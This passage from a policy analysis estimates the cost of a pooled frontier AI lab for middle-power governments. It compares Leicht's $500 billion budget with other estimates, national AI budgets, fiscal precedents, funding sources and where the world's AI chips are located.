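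The budget includes $3 billion over 18 months for foreign AI agents because the project would begin without a good coding model of its own. That comes to more than $600,000 a year for each employee, but it may not be enough. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has lately doubled about every month, and six more doublings would multiply it by 64. Access may be a bigger difficulty than money. Leicht reports that Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing frontier language models. He hopes that OpenAI would sell a large contract anyway, or that American labs would let the project run their agents on its own chips.

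The remaining $80 billion is for political support, and Leicht compares it to a package of bribes. It would protect households from higher electricity bills, subsidise power for industry, compensate people harmed by the project, and pay the regions that hosted data centres. He does not explain how he arrived at the sum. He points out that governments spent far more to protect their economies during the pandemic and the energy crisis, and that some have been considering such measures anyway. Any of this money that governments would have spent anyway is not a cost of the project. A smaller project that used less electricity would also need to placate fewer people.

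The two arithmetical problems roughly cancel out, so the total remains about $500 billion. Correcting the senior researchers' pay would cut about $6 billion and not rounding up the staff budget would cut another $2.5 billion, but a fuller electricity bill could add $10 billion.

A larger gap in the estimate is the cost after the fourth year. Leicht expects governments to keep subsidising the project until it has enough customers, but gives no figure. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of Blackwell servers costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run, mostly because the hardware has to be replaced. After cooling and other overheads, the 5.5 GW in Leicht's plan would support about 4.8 GW of servers. Those would cost about $41 billion a year, excluding staff, or more than $60 billion if the hardware lasted only three years.

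### Why other estimates are so much lower

The Paris Peace Forum blueprint, which researchers from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and other institutions wrote in November 2025, is far more optimistic about cost. They concluded that existing, planned and readily available computing could probably produce frontier models within a few years, if governments coordinated its use. They added that keeping up with the frontier would probably take significantly more investment. Their cost projections are tiny next to $500 billion:

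| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading computing cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

The projections are for one training run and one cluster, though a leading lab may undertake several of each in a year. The training-run projections start from the cost of Grok 4, including its share of the hardware and the electricity but not staff. The cluster projections start from the cost of the hardware on which xAI trained Grok 3, excluding the building and its power supply. The blueprint also leaves out the cost of serving users.

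Both projections extend past trends, with the cost of a run growing 2.4-fold a year and the cost of a cluster 1.9-fold. The cluster projection is already out of date. Amazon's New Carlisle campus has a capital cost of about $35 billion, and if computing hardware accounts for two-thirds of that, as it does at a typical site according to Epoch AI, the hardware cost around $24 billion. That is four times the projection for 2026 and more than the one for 2028. The run projection depends heavily on the choice of trend. At the 3.5-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI has measured since 2020, the leading run of 2028 would cost $21 billion instead of $6.6 billion.

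It is possible to convert the blueprint's figures into something close to Leicht's. Suppose that a project ran from 2027 to 2030 and trained one leading model a year, and that costs kept growing at the blueprint's own rate for two years beyond its last projection. The four runs would cost:

$2.8 billion + $6.6 billion + $15.9 billion + $38.2 billion ≈ $63 billion

Final training runs used between 9.6% and 22.6% of research computing at the companies that Denain and Wu examined. Dividing by those shares gives a research computing bill of $280–660 billion over the four years. Leicht budgets $300–325 billion for chips, data centres and rented computing, near the bottom of that range. This calculation extrapolates a long way from thin evidence, but it suggests that the two estimates are based on similar prices for computing. They differ in scope, because Leicht includes the cost of a laboratory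 that produces a model every year, while the blueprint covers only the finished model.

The blueprint and Leicht disagree about whether a newcomer needs all those experiments. The blueprint points to DeepSeek and Mistral, which came close to frontier performance while spending less, and argues that a partnership could do well by betting on new methods. Leicht replies that if a much better method exists, a lab with more computing and more researchers will probably find it first. Leicht's argument is stronger if the aim is to keep up with the leaders for years, but the blueprint's approach could save a great deal if the aim is a single model roughly as good as last year's best.

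### An earlier forecast

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024), written in September 2024 and posted in July 2025, projected the cost of each generation of frontier model. These projections are now old enough to check. The paper names the generations after OpenAI's GPT series, gives each a tenfold cost range in 2023 dollars, and assumes that the computing cluster costs about ten times as much as the training run.

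| Generation | Date of run | Cost of run | Size of run (FLOP) | Cost of cluster | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2022 | $10–100 million | 2 × 10^25 | $0.1–1 billion | 10,000 H100s, 10 MW |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | $0.1–1 billion | 10^26–10^27 | $1–10 billion | 100,000 H100s, 100 MW |
| GPT-6 | 2028 | $1–10 billion | 10^27–10^28 | $10–100 billion | 1 million H100s, 1 GW |
| GPT-7 | 2030 | $10–100 billion | 2 × 10^29 | $0.1–1 trillion | 10–30 million H100s, 3–8 GW |

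The GPT-5 row was accurate. Grok-3 and Grok 4 both came out in 2025 and were within the row's range of sizes, and Grok 4 cost about $500 million. The hardware for Grok-3 cost about $3 billion.

Clusters of the next size arrived before Belfield's date of 2028. Epoch AI forecast in November 2025 that several American sites would pass 1 GW during 2026, and that the largest, xAI's Colossus 2, would have 1.4 million H100-equivalents. New Carlisle has since passed 1 GW, at a cost well within Belfield's range. Belfield's date was for the training run, though, and no known run has yet reached 10^27 FLOP, so 2028 may still be about right.

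Leicht's project belongs in the GPT-7 row by cost and power, but it has less computing than that row requires. At 40% utilisation, its 7 million H100-equivalents would need more than two years to perform 2 × 10^29 FLOP. In 100 days they could perform about 2.4 × 10^28, somewhat more than a GPT-6 run. Belfield expected each gigawatt and each dollar to provide more computing by 2030 than they do with Blackwell chips.

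He was writing about a project led by the United States, with its allies sharing the cost. He compared the scale of spending to that of the F-35 fighter programme, which he noted had become notorious for exceeding its budget and timetable. Leicht's plan has more governments in charge and no single leader, and its budget has no reserve for overruns.

### Three sizes of pool

The sums that governments might actually raise range far below $500 billion, so it helps to have smaller versions of the project to compare. The small pool is $25 billion over four years, the medium pool $150 billion and the large pool $500 billion. Each spends 60% of its budget on chips and data centres, close to the share in Leicht's estimate, and pays his price of about $95,000 per chip. For the medium pool:

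$150 billion × 60% = $90 billion

$90 billion ÷ $95,000 ≈ 950,000 chips

950,000 chips × 2.3 H100s per chip ≈ 2.2 million H100-equivalents

950,000 chips × 1.83 kW per chip ≈ 1.7 GW

The last figure comes from dividing 5.5 GW by 3 million chips.

| Pool | Budget | Chips and data centres | Blackwell-class chips | H100-equivalents | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $25 billion | $15 billion | 160,000 | 0.36 million | 0.3 GW |
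| Medium | $150 billion | $90 billion | 950,000 | 2.2 million | 1.7 GW |
| Large | $500 billion | $300 billion | 3 million | 7 million | 5.5 GW |

The formula gives slightly more than 3 million chips for the large pool, but the table uses Leicht's own number. His power figure is probably too low. If so, all three pools would need about a quarter more electricity than the table shows.

Using all its chips for one run at 40% utilisation, the small pool could repeat Grok 4's training in about 40 days. It would have around two-fifths of the computing power that OpenAI used for research at the end of 2025, while the medium pool would have two and a half times as much as OpenAI used. But Epoch AI projected that the largest training run of late 2027 could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than the medium pool would own after four years of buying.

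Using the same 60% for every pool overstates what the smaller ones could do, because a project with a twentieth of the chips needs more than a twentieth of the researchers. The small pool has $10 billion left after buying its hardware. At Leicht's average pay for technical staff, that would employ about 750 people for four years, with nothing left for electricity or rented chips. The medium pool's remaining $60 billion would cover his corrected staff bill of about $56 billion, but little else. Either pool would have to pay staff much less than he proposes or buy fewer chips.

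Leicht rejects the smaller pools because he thinks a project that misses the frontier has failed. The Paris Peace Forum blueprint, by contrast, predicts that even an unsuccessful attempt would bring researchers home and leave behind useful data and infrastructure, although it says only a competitive model would properly reduce dependence on foreign suppliers.

A coalition placing orders now would probably receive Rubin chips instead of Blackwell ones. According to Bernstein's June figures, which Bu reports, a Rubin rack does 3.5 times as much 8-bit computing as a Blackwell rack. It also costs more and draws more power, so each dollar would buy roughly 1.8 times as much computing. American labs are buying the same chips, so they would get the same gain per dollar.

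## What governments could pay

Governments in the wide coalition plan to spend about $29 billion on AI computing and models, slightly more than the small pool. Only about $11 billion of that is reasonably firm. Their economies could support much larger sums. The large pool would take about half a percent of the core coalition's GDP each year, a smaller share than the EU set aside for its pandemic recovery fund. Governments would find it much harder to agree on such spending than to borrow the money for it.

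### Current AI budgets

The table covers public money for AI computing and models, plus the private money that the EU hopes to attract. It leaves out foreign companies' investment pledges and general government research budgets, such as Britain's £86 billion package. Over £14 billion of that package will go to curiosity-driven science, according to the science ministry, DSIT. The Japanese, South Korean and Australian figures come from plans and budgets that those governments announced in late 2025.

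| Government | Sum | Years | Purpose | Type of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | €1 billion | to 2027 | Computing time at AI gigafactories | Existing EU programmes |
| EU | €4 billion | from 2028 | The same, second phase | Depends on the next EU budget |
| EU member states | €5 billion | both phases | Matching the EU's share | National spending, partly pledged |
| Private investors in the EU | €20 billion | both phases | Building the gigafactories | Hoped-for private match |
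| Canada | C$2.2 billion | five years from 2024–25 | Data centres, a supercomputer, cheaper computing for firms | Spending and financing |
| UK | up to £2 billion | coming years | Public computing for AI and science | Public spending |
| UK | £500 million | from 2026 | Stakes in British AI firms | Venture capital |
| Japan | ¥1 trillion | five years from fiscal 2026 | Domestic AI models | Planned support, ¥387 billion of it in the first year |
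| South Korea | ₩2.1 trillion | 2026 | AI chips for national use | New spending |
| South Korea | about ₩30 trillion | five years | AI companies and infrastructure | Loans and investments, about half private |
| Australia | A$460 million | several years | AI research and adoption | Existing funding |

The largest European item is the gigafactories, data centres that will each hold at least 75,000 or 100,000 advanced AI chips, depending on the type of site. The €20 billion figure has had two meanings. In early 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund, which Sieker (2025), in *Built for Purpose?*, described as covering about a third of the sites' capital costs. The EU's direct contribution then shrank to €4.12 billion in the regulation that took effect in January, according to Open Future's *Who Controls Europe’s AI Future?* (2026). When the Commission opened the call for tenders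 in July 2026, €20 billion was the sum it hoped private investors would add. Public money comes to about €10 billion, as Stan (2026) reported in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*.

Half of the €10 billion would come from the EU itself. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website, gives the maximum for each of the four medium and three large projects:

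4 × €100 million + 3 × €200 million = €1 billion in the first phase

4 × €400 million + 3 × €800 million = €4 billion in the second phase

The European Union (EU) can commit only the first billion under its current budget, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies*. Under the EU's regulation, that billion comes from existing programmes. Member states must at least match whatever the EU pays.

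This money buys computing time rather than paying directly for construction. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the regulation let public authorities either contribute to the capital cost or promise to buy computing time, and that the tender used the second option. Private consortia finance and build the sites. The EU then buys computing time worth up to 17% of the cost of the computing infrastructure, and member states buy at least as much.

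A pooled project could still benefit, because the EU and the member states may assign their share of the computing time to AI labs of their choice. At Leicht's price of about $95,000 per chip, €30 billion would buy some 360,000 Blackwell-class chips. If the EU and the member states gave their entire one-third share to one project, it would have the use of the equivalent of 120,000 chips, or three-quarters of what the small pool would own. But the Commission plans to add the capacity over six and a half years, and the chips would be in as many as seven places.

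The €30 billion also looks rather low for what the Commission wants. The minimum sizes in Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) add up to 600,000 chips, which leaves about $57,000 for each chip and its share of the building. That is plausible for a mixture of newer and older chips, or if the Commission counts in H100-equivalents, as Sieker did in 2025. It would not pay for 600,000 Blackwell-class chips at any of the prices discussed earlier.

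Canada's programme is much smaller. The OECD's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* (2026) describes a C$2 billion commitment over five years, divided among private data centres, public supercomputing and a fund that helps companies pay for computing. Hemmadi (2024), in *Canada to spend hundreds of millions to build new AI supercomputer*, reported C$700 million for the private data centres and C$300 million for the fund. The November 2025 budget raised the supercomputer programme from C$700 million to C$925.6 million, according to the Canadian news site The Logic. Miller (2026), in *Canada Invests CAD $2 Billion in AI*, reported that the national strategy of June 2026 also included C$2 billion over five years. It is unclear how much of this was new, so the table does not add it.

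Some of the Canadian money already supports American suppliers. Ottawa gave Cohere C$240 million in financing for computing at an Ontario data centre that, according to The Logic, was built by CoreWeave, a New Jersey company.

Britain's main commitment is the "up to £2 billion" in the UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap*. The government has also committed £500 million to a unit that acts as a venture capital fund inside government, according to TelecomTV's *UK government unveils £500m sovereign AI fund* (2026). The two sums may overlap.

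Japan and South Korea are spending more on AI relative to their size than the others. Japan's ¥1 trillion would support a domestic effort to build large AI models, so it is the closest in the table to funding for a frontier project. A broader Japanese plan, worth ¥10 trillion by 2030, goes mostly to making semiconductors. South Korea's government has put about ₩10 trillion into AI for 2026, but spread it over uses ranging from training courses to robots. The ₩2.1 trillion in the table is for chips.

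### What one project could take over

The next table converts these sums into dollars. It uses the rate of $1.15 to the euro from *EU aims for seven AI gigafactories with €10 billion plan* (Foo, 2026) and rough recent rates for the other currencies. The first column counts only the first phase of the gigafactories and the first year of the Japanese and South Korean programmes. The second assumes that every plan goes ahead and that South Korea spends as much on chips in each of the next three years as in 2026. Both columns leave out South Korea's ₩30 trillion because it consists of loans and investments that have to earn a return.

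| | Reasonably firm | If every plan goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| EU and member states | $2.3 billion | $11.5 billion |
| Canada | $1.6 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Australia | $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Core coalition | $4.2 billion | $13.4 billion |
| UK | $3.3 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Japan | $2.5 billion | $6.5 billion |
| South Korea | $1.4 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Wide coalition | $11.4 billion | $29.0 billion |

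The core coalition could therefore cover about half of the small pool by redirecting everything. The wide coalition could just about cover all of it, although some of the European money would arrive after the four years end. The medium pool is five times the wide coalition's total, and the large pool is 17 times that total.

Even these totals overstate what governments could redirect, because the money already has other uses. Canada and Britain, for example, are building computers for their scientists and start-ups, who would object to losing the funds. Governments have also spent part of the money already.

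The EU tends to divide its AI money into small pieces. Open Future's February analysis describes a €221.8 million set of research calls that the Commission presented as funding for trustworthy AI services and strategic autonomy. The calls covered fifteen topics, including quantum photonics, two-dimensional materials and virtual worlds. Leicht has the same complaint about the gigafactories, which he thinks began as a good idea but lost their ambition in Brussels.

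### The pools as a share of GDP

Existing AI budgets are a poor guide to what governments could pay if they considered the project essential. The International Monetary Fund puts 2025 GDP at about $21 trillion for the EU, $2.3 trillion for Canada and $1.8 trillion for Australia, for a core coalition total of about $25 trillion. Adding Japan ($4.3 trillion), the UK ($4 trillion) and South Korea ($1.9 trillion) brings the wide coalition to about $35 trillion.

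| Pool | Cost per year | Share of core coalition's GDP | Share of wide coalition's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $6.25 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Medium | $37.5 billion | 0.15% | 0.11% |
| Large | $125 billion | 0.50% | 0.35% |

European governments have committed larger shares than this several times since 2020.

| Programme | Sum | Period | Rough share of GDP per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU pandemic recovery fund | up to €807 billion | 2021–26 | 0.8% of the EU's |
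| EU countries' energy support | about €650 billion | late 2021 to early 2023 | over 2% of the EU's |
| German infrastructure fund | €500 billion | 12 years from 2025 | 0.9% of Germany's |
| German armed forces fund | €100 billion | about five years from 2022 | 0.5% of Germany's |
| Rise in EU countries' defence spending | €38 billion | 2024 to 2025 | 0.2% of the EU's |

The defence figure is a useful comparison because governments didn't need to create a new institution to spend the money. EU countries' defence budgets rose from €343 billion to about €381 billion in one year. The increase of €38 billion ($44 billion) is more than the medium pool would cost annually. Most EU members have promised NATO to spend 3.5% of GDP on core defence by 2035. For a country now at 2%, that means spending an extra 1.5% of GDP a year, three times the share the core coalition would contribute to the large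 pool.

Leicht compares his $500 billion to Germany's special debt packages. The totals are similar, since $500 billion is about €435 billion. But Germany is spreading its infrastructure money over twelve years, so the large pool would spend two and a half times as much each year.

If governments borrowed the whole $500 billion at 4%, the interest would be $20 billion a year, under 0.1% of the core coalition's GDP. Investors would probably lend the money, but several members are already heavily indebted, partly because of the crisis programmes in the table. The EU has to start repaying its pandemic borrowing in 2028, just when a pooled project would need the most money.

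Energy support also went straight to households and companies with high bills, and much of the recovery fund paid for projects that member states had chosen themselves, so voters could see the benefit fairly quickly. A frontier lab, by contrast, would spend several years and a great deal of money before it had anything to show, and it could fail.

### Why governments find it hard to commit

If core members split the cost in proportion to GDP, the EU's share of the large pool would be about €91 billion a year. That is nearly half of the entire EU budget for 2026, which PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Council gives green light to the EU’s annual budget for 2026* (2025) puts at €192.8 billion in commitments. The EU's share would be about 14% of that budget for the medium pool and a little over 2% for the small pool. Only the small pool could plausibly be funded from the ordinary EU budget, and even then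 other programmes would have to shrink.

The obvious source of more money is the EU's next long-term budget, for 2028 to 2034. The Commission proposed nearly €2 trillion, but all 27 governments have to agree. Southern and eastern members want more for farming and poorer regions, while others want to spend less overall (Vasques, *EU leaders aim for October draft deal on €2 trillion budget*, 2026). Leaders missed their October target. In November the European Council's president, António Costa, offered a compromise that cut the Commission's proposal by 10% (The New Union Post, *Costa's 2028-2034 MFF nego box further cuts Global Europe*, 2026). A special summit later that month ended without a deal, and Euronews expressed serious doubt that leaders would agree by the end of the year (*What now for the EU budget after a chaotic, inconclusive summit?*, 2026). The €4 billion for the gigafactories'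 second phase depends on this negotiation.

The need for unanimity also makes joint borrowing difficult. In April 2026 the EU adopted a €90 billion loan to Ukraine that Hungary had previously blocked (Papunen and Zamponi, 2026, *Outcome of the meetings of EU leaders, 23 24 April 2026*). The loan is worth about two-thirds of the medium pool, so joint borrowing on this scale is possible. But the EU agreed to it in response to the invasion of a neighbour, and even then one government was able to delay it.

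EU governments have ways around a veto. The yearly EU budget needs only a qualified majority, although it must stay within the long-term budget (Council of the EU, 2025). In 2025 the EU created SAFE, a €150 billion programme of joint borrowing for defence, under an emergency clause that also requires only a qualified majority. The Commission borrows the money and lends it to members, who repay their own loans. SAFE took about two months from proposal to adoption. It is slightly larger than the medium pool, and Canada, a non-European member of the core coalition, negotiated its way in at the end of 2025. Britain also tried to join, but its talks failed that November over how much it should pay. Willing governments could also bypass the EU budget by signing a separate treaty.

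National debt rules would still apply. EU rules limit members' deficits to 3% of GDP and require them to keep their spending to an agreed path. Members can currently ask to exceed that path by up to 1.5% of GDP for defence. A frontier AI project would fit easily within this allowance if the Commission agreed to treat it as defence, but members also need the allowance for weapons. Germany has a stricter rule in its constitution, and its infrastructure fund required a two-thirds majority in parliament. Canada has more freedom, but BetaKit's *AI strategy pillars, new SMB procurement program revealed* gives its federal deficit for 2025–26 as C$66.9 billion. Canada's share of the large pool would be about C$16 billion a year, which would increase that deficit by a quarter.

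Most governments also set their spending one year at a time, which has already delayed the EU's AI gigafactories. In November 2026, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), from the EU's joint supercomputing body, EuroHPC JU, gave bidders for the medium sites until February 2027 because some member states had not completed their budget procedures. Those governments each had to promise only a few hundred million euros. A pooled project would need them to renew commitments several times larger every year, possibly after elections. Germany avoids yearly renewals with special funds that parliament approves once, and the project would need something similar.

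Each member also wants the money spent at home. A government's pledge to the gigafactories applies only if the EU chooses a site on its territory. Otherwise the pledge lapses, according to EuroHPC JU, although the government may volunteer to support another site. France has said it will bid alone. SAFE similarly requires that at least 65% of the value of what members buy come from the EU or a few close partners. A project that spends most of its money on American-designed chips could not meet that requirement.

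The European Space Agency, which includes Britain, Norway and Switzerland and has Canada as an associate, offers a better model. In November 2025 its members promised it €22.1 billion over three years, which is about the size of the small pool. They accept the arrangement largely because the agency gives each country's industry contracts roughly in proportion to the country's contribution. A frontier AI project could divide up buildings, power equipment and operating jobs this way, but not chips or a small research team that works best in one or two cities.

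These precedents suggest a rough limit on what governments could pay. The small pool would need no more than a space agency's budget, and the coalition could probably raise it within a year or two if a few large members wanted it. The medium pool would require a new borrowing programme about as big as SAFE, but for something most finance ministries consider speculative. That is possible, and another American cut-off would make it more likely. The large pool would need an emergency far more serious than the nineteen days without Fable, one that governments took as seriously as the pandemic or the loss of Russian gas.

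### Pension funds, wealth funds and industry

Leicht expects governments to pay first because he thinks the coalition's combined venture capital markets could not support a project of this size. British figures support his view. TelecomTV reports that the country's start-ups of every kind raised about £6 billion ($8 billion) in 2025, barely more than the small pool's total for one year.

Pension funds have far more money. Canada's eight largest public funds manage over C$2 trillion, Australia's retirement funds over A$4 trillion, and Japan's government pension fund over ¥250 trillion. Together they manage more than $5.5 trillion, and the large pool would take about 9% of that. But their managers have a legal duty to the pensioners, and a new lab with no product is a poor investment. Canada has begun to encourage such funds to take more risk at home, with a C$1 billion initiative that Signal49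 Research's *The Future is Now* describes as a way to attract pension and institutional investors. The initiative is small, and it is for venture and growth capital in general.

A data centre leased to a government would suit pension funds much better. They already own similar buildings, and rent under a long contract is the sort of income they want. Buildings, cooling and electrical systems make up 20–30% of a site's capital cost on Phillips-Robins and colleagues' figures, so pension funds could provide $18–27 billion of the medium pool's $90 billion for hardware. This would reduce governments' upfront costs but not the risk to taxpayers, since the government would owe the rent whether or not the project succeeded.

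Norway's sovereign wealth fund holds about $2 trillion, and Leicht would invite Norway to cooperate, but the fund's rules are a serious obstacle. It has to invest abroad, spread its holdings widely and, with few exceptions, avoid companies not listed on a stock exchange. It could buy bonds that the coalition issued, but buying a large stake in the lab would require Norway's parliament to change a policy that has served the country well. The fund also already profits from the American companies that the project would compete with.

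The Gulf states are much more willing to invest. *A Gulf-European Pathway to Middle Power AI*, from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the region, lists several recent deals. In June 2026 the Abu Dhabi investor MGX joined France's public investment bank and Mistral in a plan to expand a network of data centres to as much as 3 GW and give Mistral priority access. In September the United Arab Emirates announced €40 billion of investment in Germany, including about 1 GW of data centres. Iranian attacks on data centres in the Gulf have given these investors another reason to build elsewhere.

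€40 billion is almost twice the small pool, but it does not belong in the coalition's total because it is meant for many kinds of commercial ventures and the governments that receive it cannot spend it as they like. Gulf investors also want European customers for their own data centres, which use American chips that come with American restrictions. MGX has invested in OpenAI. A coalition that wanted a model free from American control would be taking money from a shareholder in an American competitor, and from a government that needs US permission to buy chips.

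Leicht also hopes to raise money from industrial companies by offering them exclusive access to the models, or versions adapted to their products. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, set a precedent when it invested €1.3 billion in Mistral in 2025. That was a very large investment by European standards, but it would take about 100 like it to fill the medium pool.

The gigafactory competition will soon give a better idea of how much private capital is available. Bertuzzi reports that 76 groups expressed interest early on, but doing so cost them nothing. According to Agence Europe, final bids for the three largest sites were due on 3 December 2026, and only Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain are taking part in that half of the competition.

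Investors mainly want to know who will rent the chips. Sieker found that only leading AI labs generate enough work to fill such a site, and that Europe has just one, Mistral. The tender therefore allows international companies, including hyperscalers, to be the main customers at first. That may well bring in the €20 billion, but part of the new capacity would then serve the American companies Europe wants to depend on less. A pooled project would solve the demand problem by being a large European customer, but its governments would then pay for most of the computing, whoever financed the buildings.

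### Public equity and later revenue

Leicht proposes that member governments own the lab and perhaps sell part of it later. The plan follows the example of Airbus, where European governments carried the early risk. He would also forbid members from withdrawing their shares early, so a government that left the project would lose what it had put in.

The last part is the most convincing because it gives members a financial reason to stay when Washington offers them something better. But it works only after they have paid in a substantial amount. In the first year, a government would still lose little by leaving.

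The project is harder to justify as an investment. If the large pool had a one-in-four chance of producing a competitive lab, and a failed lab was worth nothing, a successful lab would have to be worth $2 trillion for governments to expect to recover their $500 billion, before interest. That is a demanding target for a company whose main advantage would be not being American. Governments may still think the project worthwhile for security, as they do with fighter aircraft, but then they should count the money as spent. The governments that supported Airbus waited roughly two decades for it to make a profit.

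Buying shares in the lab might help governments with the debt rules. Under EU accounting, a government that buys shares on terms a private investor would accept does not add to its deficit, although borrowing to buy them adds to its debt. That test would be hard to meet if the lab needed subsidies for years. Canada's new sovereign wealth fund, which is starting with C$25 billion, could in principle buy such shares, but the full amount would cover only about two-fifths of Canada's contribution to the large pool over four years.

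Revenue could eventually reduce what governments have to pay. After the fourth year, the large pool's hardware would cost about $41 billion a year to own and run, and staff would cost another $14 billion at Leicht's rates of pay. To cover that, the lab would need revenue equal to about four-fifths of what Anthropic was earning in the third quarter of 2026. Leicht expects the first customers to be the member governments themselves and private companies with strict security needs. He adds that members might have to use protectionist measures to push their other companies into using the lab's models. If those models were worse than the American ones, these companies would be paying for the project twice, through their taxes and by buying worse models.

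## The chips middle powers have and could buy

Middle powers have few of the world's AI chips, so a pooled project would have to buy most of what it needed. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. All other countries, including India and the Gulf states, share the remaining 18%, though the wide coalition alone produces about 30% of world GDP.

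### Where the chips are

Epoch AI published this estimate in October 2026 and based it mainly on customs records. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) explains that almost all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan, so trade data show where most of them went next. The American share is rising and reached 78% of the computing power added in the first half of 2026.

China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only 10% of the computing power, because export controls keep it from buying the best ones. Coalition members face no such limit, so a count of chips would understate their computing power.

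Smuggling makes the customs figures less reliable. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total. Some of those chips probably entered another country legally first, which hardly affects the American share but could distort the figure for a small importer.

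No coalition member comes close to the United States or China in AI computing power. In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the total performance of the GPU clusters (large groups of linked AI chips) on Epoch AI's public list, China had 15%, and everyone else had about a tenth. Germany, France and Japan, which have long been strong in scientific supercomputing, had only marginal shares. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put Britain in the same position.

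The best count for Europe comes from *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), a paper from RAND, an American research organisation. It found about 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation in Europe at the start of 2026, against roughly 1.4 million in the United States. With all confirmed and likely projects added, Europe would have 3.2 million by 2030 and the United States at least 19.4 million.

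Most of the large numbers for the other members are plans. In October 2025 Nvidia said it would supply more than 260,000 chips to South Korea, about 50,000 of them for government-backed computing. If these are all Blackwell chips, they amount to about 600,000 H100-equivalents, nearly five times RAND's count for Europe. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announced data centres of 3 GW and 1 GW in South Korea and of 2.4 GW and 1.2 GW in Canada, as well as plans for several hundred megawatts each in Japan and Australia. Canada's two sites could hold 4.7 million H100-equivalents if filled with Blackwell chips, but projects announced on this scale often shrink.

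### Why the two counts disagree

RAND's figures for Europe and the United States add up to 1.5 million H100-equivalents. But the world total had passed 15 million by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, and the United States had most of it. OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million, more than RAND's figure for the whole United States.

RAND's total is smaller because it counted known clusters, while Epoch AI's covers all the chips that the main designers sold. RAND divides its clusters into operational, confirmed and likely. Epoch AI's list of clusters has similar labels, so RAND probably used that list or one much like it. Epoch AI estimates that its list covers only 10–20% of the performance of the world's GPU clusters, which is consistent with RAND's 1.5 million being about a tenth of the world total. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used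 Epoch AI's cluster data, warned that the Chinese figures were lower bounds.

According to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), Epoch AI knew of more than 60 very large AI data centres in July 2026, including some still under construction. Together they came to about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the computing power then deployed.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates chip deliveries by dividing chip companies' revenue by the prices of their chips. The estimates include chips at sites nobody has listed, but also chips still waiting for installation, which can take months. Most of the estimates could be off by about half in either direction.

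Sales and customs data are therefore better for judging a country's share of the world's computing power and whether that share is growing. The list of clusters is better for a government that wants to know where it could train a model next year, because it identifies particular sites, their size and their owners. Many of the chips that appear only in the sales data are probably in groups too small to be of much use for a large training run.

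RAND found that Europe had 9% as much computing power as the United States. If the list is equally incomplete for both, and the United States had 72% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, then Europe had about 1.3 million. The true figure could easily be half or double that. The estimate would be too low if the list covers the United States more fully, since giant American campuses are hard to miss, but too high if it covers Europe more fully, since European governments publish a lot about their supercomputers.

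RAND's projections have the same limitation. On Epoch AI's figures, American buyers probably passed 19.4 million H100-equivalents in the first half of 2026, four years earlier than RAND projected. RAND's 3.2 million for Europe is also a count of listed projects rather than a forecast. Europe 2031, which tries to forecast total capacity, expects 21 GW in Europe by 2031. With Blackwell chips, that would be about 27 million H100-equivalents, eight times RAND's figure. RAND's ratio may still be informative. If Europe built everything it now plans, the American lead over Europe would shrink from 11:1 to 6:1.

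### What Europe's known chips could train

Suppose a coalition ran all 123,000 H100-equivalents in RAND's estimate as one machine, at 40% utilisation, to repeat Grok 4's training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

123,000 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.40 ≈ 4.9 × 10^19 FLOP per second

5 × 10^26 FLOP ÷ 4.9 × 10^19 FLOP per second ≈ 10.2 million seconds, or 118 days

Europe's known chips could therefore repeat the largest known training run in about four months. That would meet the easiest of the three targets, but every other user would have to stop using the chips for those four months. The chips are also in many places, and linking them would probably lower their utilisation. At 20% utilisation, the run would take nearly eight months.

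These chips would be far too few for a whole research programme. OpenAI had about seven times as much computing power for research alone at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's New Carlisle campus had 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, more than twice RAND's total for Europe half a year later.

### Location, ownership and control

A government can't simply use the chips on its territory. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes activities in a country from those of companies headquartered there. It links Swiss companies to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but Swiss territory to only one. Vietnam has four positions on its territory and one through its companies. Liu and Turobov add that neither kind of link is enough to give a government control.

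American companies own much of the computing power in other countries. The hyperscalers and Oracle held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, and SpaceXAI had about 3%. The American cloud company CoreWeave had 850 MW of active data centres according to Epoch AI, which would be about 4%. Subtracting these and China's 10% leaves 12% for all other owners, some of whom are also American. But 18% of the world's computing power is outside the United States and China, so American companies probably own at least a third of that 18%. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different dates.

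An owner may also have promised its chips to someone else. Nebius in Amsterdam and Nscale in London, two of Europe's largest AI cloud companies, both have big contracts to supply Microsoft. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips under the company that owns them rather than the lab that rents them, so even a table of owners would not show how much European capacity is free.

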